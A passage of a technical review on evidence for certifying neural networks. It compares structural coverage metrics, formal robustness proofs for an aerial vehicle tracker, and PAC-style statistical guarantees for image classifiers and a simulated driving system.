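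RobOT is closer to DO-178C than the 2019 method is, in that it starts from a requirement. But the evidence it produces for a safety case is accuracy under named attacks and does not include coverage. *QuoTe*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, again including Sun, extended the approach from robustness to fairness and from images to tabular data.

### Does SS coverage reflect the variety of the tests?

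Robustness is only one reason to want a thorough test suite. A suite for a digit reader is inadequate if it contains only zeros, however many there are. So in 2019 Sun and colleagues treated each digit as a function to cover. They measured coverage using only the test images of 0, then those of 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten digits.

Neuron coverage was above 90% when the tests contained only zeros, so it was useless for this purpose. SS coverage rose roughly in a straight line as Sun and colleagues added other digits. They concluded that SS coverage is a good proxy for functional coverage, meaning the share of the network's functions that the tests exercise.

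Usman and colleagues, with Sun again among them, repeated the idea in their 2022 study of coverage metrics, which also introduced a measuring tool called DNNCov. This time SS coverage was 0% however many digits the suite contained. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | 2019 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test images | more with each digit, up to 10,000 | always 800 |
| Networks | ten fully connected | one convolutional |
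| Items to cover | pairs of single neurons | pairs of feature maps |
| SS coverage | rises with each digit | 0% throughout |

The growing test set is a serious flaw in the 2019 experiment. MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit, so the full set contains about a hundred times as many pairs of tests as the zeros alone. Adding tests cannot lower SS coverage and often raises it, so coverage might have risen even if every added image had been another zero. Comparing 1,000 zeros with 1,000 mixed digits would have separated the effect of variety from that of size, but Sun and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

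But the 2022 result doesn't prove the opposite, because a score stuck at 0% can't vary with anything. Since a feature map flips only when all its neurons do, two ordinary images will rarely cover a pair. Feature maps don't always force the score to zero, though. The three LeNets scored 6% to 44% with all 10,000 test images. The experiment does show that SS coverage can be useless for a test set of 800 images, which is a practical problem for anyone who has to label the tests by hand.

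Sun's looser criteria did better. Of the 14 metrics and settings that Usman and colleagues tried, 11, including VS and VV coverage, were highest for the suite with all ten digits. The team also counted how many pairs of tests covered each item. With the suite fixed at 800 images, the average count for VS coverage rose from about 15,000 with one digit to 44,000 with ten. Accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5% throughout, so coverage can add information here that accuracy doesn't, although the criterion closest to MC/DC doesn't provide it.

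### Adversarial and poisoned inputs

Usman and colleagues then kept the test suite at 1,000 images and replaced up to 10% of them with adversarial examples made by FGSM. Ten of the 14 metrics rose, including SS, SV and VS coverage. This gives some support to the 2019 claim, although the changes to the images were large, up to 0.3 per pixel. A tester with labels would also have noticed the difference without measuring coverage, since accuracy fell from 98.2% to 88.5%.

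The criteria did worse on a fault an attacker had planted. In a poisoning attack, someone alters part of the training data so that the network learns a hidden rule, called a backdoor. Usman and colleagues added a small white square to 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, which taught the network to read any digit with that square as a 7. The network still got 98.63% of clean test images right, but only 10.38% of those with the square.

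Mixing images with the square into the test suite produced no useful signal in any of Sun's four criteria. SS coverage stayed at 0%, VV coverage stayed at 100%, and SV and VS coverage fell slightly. Neuron coverage gave no useful signal either. Coverage did rise under five settings, which belong to criteria that track finer ranges of a neuron's output, values outside the range seen in training, or the most active neurons in each layer.

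Usman and colleagues conclude that many structural metrics are insensitive to both functional diversity and a test suite's ability to detect defects. Their counts support this conclusion much better for poisoning, where 5 of the 14 settings responded, than for label variety, where 11 did. They planned to develop structural metrics that also carry some meaning, for example with activation patterns.

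## What evidence beyond coverage could support certification?

Sun has also worked on mathematical proofs and statistical guarantees. Both can support a definite claim about untested inputs, which passed tests can't.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reviews 202 papers and treats testing as a compromise. Proving even a simple property of a network requires a great deal of computation as the network grows. Testing requires less and works on large networks, but it gives up "provable guarantees".

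| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | The network fails, or passes, on this input | Every input that nobody tried |
| Proof | The property holds for every input in a stated range | Inputs outside the range, and anything the mathematical model omits |
| Statistical guarantee | At most a stated share of cases fail, with stated confidence | Which cases fail, and what happens if cases arise in different proportions |

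Wang and colleagues gave a similar reason for building RobOT in 2021, saying that verification takes a lot of computation and scales only to limited kinds of model and property. In *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) say verification is usually limited to networks with hundreds to thousands of neurons, whereas one image classifier in their own experiments has almost 37 million.

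In their survey, Huang and colleagues, including Sun, say that attack and defence techniques can't directly certify a network because they don't provide clear assurance evidence. Sun also co-wrote RobOT, whose main result is accuracy under two specific attacks. By the survey's standard, that result isn't certification evidence either.

### When the network fails, does the system fail?

A certifier approves a whole system, and the neural network is only one part of it. In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) studied a system that follows one vehicle through aerial video. The cameras cover about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames a second, and each vehicle is less than ten pixels across. Neural networks detect the moving vehicles. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements, predicts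 where the target will be in the next frame and picks the detection nearest to that point. If it finds no detection within its search range, it relies on its prediction, and the range grows.

The team used DeepConcolic to alter one to four successive frames so that the networks missed vehicles. Some alterations pulled the tracker well away from its target, while others made it drift and then come back. Altering more frames didn't always increase the error. On one track, changing frames 9 and 10 caused a larger error than changing frames 9, 10 and 11.

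Sun and colleagues conclude that testing the networks in isolation is not enough. This conclusion is a problem for the 2019 coverage experiments, which counted every adversarial example as a failure, whether or not it would have harmed a larger system. The tracking paper illustrates recovery from network failures with example tracks but gives no recovery rate, so a certifier couldn't use it to discount those failures.

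### A proof about the tracker

*Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics* (2020) moved from testing such systems to verifying whether they would still work if an attacker could fool their network without being noticed. Huang, Zhou and colleagues, again including Sun, extended this work in *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (2020) and applied it to the same vehicle tracker. They revised the paper in 2024.

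A proof needs a model of everything the system could do. In this model, a state consists of the filter's estimate of the target's position and speed, plus the uncertainty of that estimate. The next state depends on which detection the filter picks. Only a few vehicles are ever close enough to be picked, so the possible tracks form a tree that a computer can search completely.

The attacker steers the filter by hiding vehicles from the network. Since the filter picks the nearest detection, making it choose the third-nearest means hiding the first two. Hiding a vehicle has a cost, which is the size of the image change needed to make the network miss it. Huang and colleagues then calculate two numbers:

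- **Robustness:** the lowest total cost at which the tracking error, added up over all frames, exceeds a tolerance.
- **Resilience:** the smallest peak error after which the tracker is still off target at the end.

A higher number is better in both cases. A robustness figure of 6.81 means that no modelled attack smaller than 6.81 can push the tracker past its tolerance.

That is the figure they found for one scene, with a 20-step track and an attack on steps 6 to 8. The search produced 17 possible tracks, the original and 16 under attack. They set the tolerance at 120 for the accumulated error and 1 for the final error. These are five of the attacked tracks:

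| Track | Cost of attack | Accumulated error | Peak error | Final error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 |

Track 11 is the successful attack that takes the least effort. Track 3 takes nearly twice as much effort and does almost no harm. On Track 5, the tracker fails the robustness test because its accumulated error exceeds the tolerance, but it passes the resilience test because it is back on target by the end. Of the 16 attacks, eight break the robustness tolerance, and the tracker recovers from two of them.

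The analysis also led Huang and colleagues to improve the design. They added a monitor that raises an alarm when the filter's uncertainty grows, and extra filters that follow the neighbouring vehicles so that the main one doesn't mistake a neighbour for its target. Together these eliminated all 16 attacked tracks in the scene, counting those that the monitor only flagged. An alarm doesn't put the tracker back on the right car, and the extra filters work less well on bends because the main filter models its target as moving in a nearly straight line. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the redesign improved resilience.

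The proof covers every choice of detection in one recorded scene, under one kind of attack. It assumes that the attacker can make vehicles disappear but can't shift their apparent positions, and that no component breaks down. A different road or a longer attack needs a new search, which can become impractical because the problem is NP-complete.

The robustness figure of 6.81 also depends on the methods used to calculate it. Huang and colleagues use DeepConcolic or an attack called DeepFool to find small image changes that hide a vehicle, but neither proves that no smaller change would work. If smaller changes could hide the same vehicles, the true figure would be below 6.81. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack algorithm could change their results. The search through the tracks is exhaustive, but it may overestimate how much image change each track requires.

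### Giving up certainty to handle larger networks

Li, Yang and colleagues, with Sun as a co-author, weakened the claim so that they could make it about much larger networks. Instead of showing that a network labels every slightly altered copy of an image correctly, they aim for a statement of this form:

P(the network keeps the correct label) ≥ 99%, with 99.9% confidence

The 99% refers to altered images drawn at random from a stated range. The 99.9% is a confidence level, which allows for the chance that the method's sample is unrepresentative. This type of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

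Their tool, DeepPAC, gets there in three steps:

1. It samples altered images and records how far each rival label's score is above or below the correct label's.
2. It fits a linear formula to those differences and finds a margin that covers the formula's error on the samples.
3. It works out the formula's worst value over the whole range and adds the margin. If the result is below zero, the correct label stays ahead and the image passes.

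Li and colleagues give a small example, a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each vary between −1 and 1. From the samples they get

rival's score − correct score ≈ −22.41 + 2.80x₁ − 9.10x₂

with a margin of 9.82. The worst case is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the formula gives about −10.51. Adding the margin gives −0.69, which is still negative, so the network passes. This takes 2,182 samples. The number needed depends on the error rate, the confidence and the number of quantities to fit, but not on how many neurons the network has. DeepPAC can therefore handle networks that are far too large for a proof.

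A PAC guarantee can also provide almost no protection against an attacker. Li and colleagues ran an earlier statistical tool, PROVERO, on 12 networks to find how much each pixel could change before the guarantee failed. In most cases the limit was more than 100 brightness levels out of 255, yet the PGD attack found adversarial examples well within it. PROVERO's guarantee could still be correct, because adversarial examples may make up such a tiny share of the range that random sampling rarely finds the ones an attacker searches for.

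DeepPAC's estimates were much more conservative, mostly falling between the range that a proof tool, ERAN, could verify and the point at which PGD succeeded. This is good evidence that the linear formula helps, because it uses the size of the network's lead and not just whether each sample passed. But the formal guarantee still allows failures in up to 1% of the range, and Li and colleagues draw their samples uniformly, while the inputs produced by attackers or dirty camera lenses are not uniformly distributed.

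They then applied DeepPAC to two large ImageNet classifiers, both trained to resist attacks, allowing pixel values to change by up to 4 levels out of 255. On a ten-class version of the task, 30 of 50 images passed for one network and 29 for the other, in under half an hour each. PGD found only one adversarial example per network, which leaves about 20 images per network that DeepPAC couldn't pass and PGD couldn't break. With all 1,000 classes and a faster but cruder version of DeepPAC, only 10 and 6 images passed.

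DeepPAC needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so Li and colleagues also tried it on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service. A photograph of a dandelion failed the check. When they submitted the worst case the formula predicted, the service's top label changed to "sky". So a failed check can also give the developer a test that exposes a real fault.

DeepPAC can also be combined with test selection. The images that DeepGini rated most uncertain tended to be those for which DeepPAC found the smallest safe range, with correlations from −0.36 to −0.74 across the 12 networks. A developer could use DeepGini's score, which takes little compute, to choose which images to put through DeepPAC's more demanding analysis.

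### A statistical guarantee for a driving system

Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), again with Sun, applied the same idea to a complete driving system in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*. They chose LAV, which then ranked third on the public leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator. They wanted to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the car avoids a collision in at least 99% of runs of a given scenario.

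They used five scenarios, each in two variants: a car ahead brakes hard, a pedestrian walks ahead, another car runs a red light, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses at a junction, and a car cuts in from in front of a parked van or similar obstacle. Within each scenario they varied conditions such as the other road user's speed, the starting distance and eight aspects of the weather. A run counted as safe if the car never came within 10 centimetres of the other road user. This criterion is very lenient, since passing a pedestrian at 11 centimetres would count as safe.

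The closest distance in a run depends on both the driving software and the simulator, so nobody can write down a formula for it. Li and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to predict it from the scenario's settings. They measured how far the predictions were from the simulated results, subtracted that margin from the predicted distance, and used verification tools to check whether the result stayed above 0.1 metres for every setting. The proof applies to the small network, and its connection to the driving system is statistical.

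Three of the ten variants passed, including one with emergency braking and both with a pedestrian ahead. Failure of the other seven doesn't necessarily mean that a crash was likely. The other emergency-braking variant failed because the small network predicted a gap of 5.49 metres at the reported counterexample, which was less than the 6.87-metre margin of error. A more accurate predictor might have let it pass.

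Before the final analysis, Li and colleagues found that LAV sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no reason. This happened in 1 of 3,000 runs with a pedestrian ahead and 26 of 3,000 with a car running a red light. They discarded those runs and retrained the predictor, which cut the margin in the pedestrian scenario from 13.44 to 0.71 metres. Finding the fault was useful, but the results now describe only the runs in which it didn't occur. The discarded red-light runs were 0.87% of that scenario's total, almost the whole 1% allowance. The safety property wouldn't have caught the fault, because a car that stops dead keeps its distance from whatever is ahead.

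For a variant that fails, the method can also map the most dangerous conditions. In the cut-in scenario, LAV did better when the other car was fast and the distances were long, but no combination of the two distances made it safe at every speed. A developer could use such a map to restrict where and when the system may drive, but would need to check it against the real system because it describes the small network.

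A 1% failure rate is also high for something drivers meet often. The paper's formula requires about 1,600 sampled runs for a 1% error rate and nearly 16 million for a rate of one in a million at the same confidence. The margin has to cover the predictor's largest error across all the runs, so more runs could also make the check harder to pass.

The result depends on the simulator and on how often each condition appears in the samples. If fog is rarer in the samples than on the road, a car that drives badly in fog will look safer than it is. Li, Qin and colleagues published a journal version of the work, *QuantiVA* (2024), but the difficulty remains. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* (2025) criticises guarantees for camera-based systems that hold only under rigid assumptions, such as a single known distribution of conditions. Even within one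 simulator, the choice of tests can change the result. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) compared its own assessment of four driving systems with their CARLA leaderboard results and found significant discrepancies, which it attributes to different ways of generating tests and assessing risk.

### What would a certifier accept?

Usman and colleagues predicted in 2022 that structural coverage would be more likely than other measures to be used in certification, because it is popular and resembles established measures for ordinary software. Regulators such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decide this, along with the bodies that write standards for machine learning. These bodies include SAE and EUROCAE (ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation) and ISO (ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles).

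Assessors' familiarity with MC/DC has some value. Sun and colleagues note in the tracking study that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, also recommends MC/DC. But an assessor who knows MC/DC from ordinary software could easily read too much into an SS coverage percentage.

Huang and colleagues' survey describes certification as showing an authority, before a product goes into use, that its behaviour meets a set of high-level requirements. "Keep clear of other road users when the car ahead brakes" is such a requirement, and the driving study provides direct but weak evidence on whether it is met. A coverage goal such as "Flip this pair of neurons" is not a high-level requirement. On this description, the statistical evidence is closer to what a certifier needs than the coverage evidence is, even with a 1% failure rate and a 10-centimetre gap.

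The two fields would also have to agree on their terms. Huang and colleagues note in their verification paper that "robustness" in machine learning usually concerns small, often malicious changes to an input, while the IEEE's software vocabulary uses it to mean working correctly when inputs are invalid. They recommend aligning the machine-learning definitions with the established ones. Otherwise, a developer could demonstrate one kind of robustness when the assessor had asked for the other.

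A certifier would have to accept the assumptions as well as the result. For the tracker, the developer would need to show that no easier attack exists and that hiding vehicles is the main threat. For the driving system, the developer would need evidence that CARLA's cars, cameras and weather are close enough to real ones, and that the sampled conditions match those on the roads where the car will drive. That evidence has to come from outside the proof or the statistics, and much of it would be measurements of real roads and vehicles.
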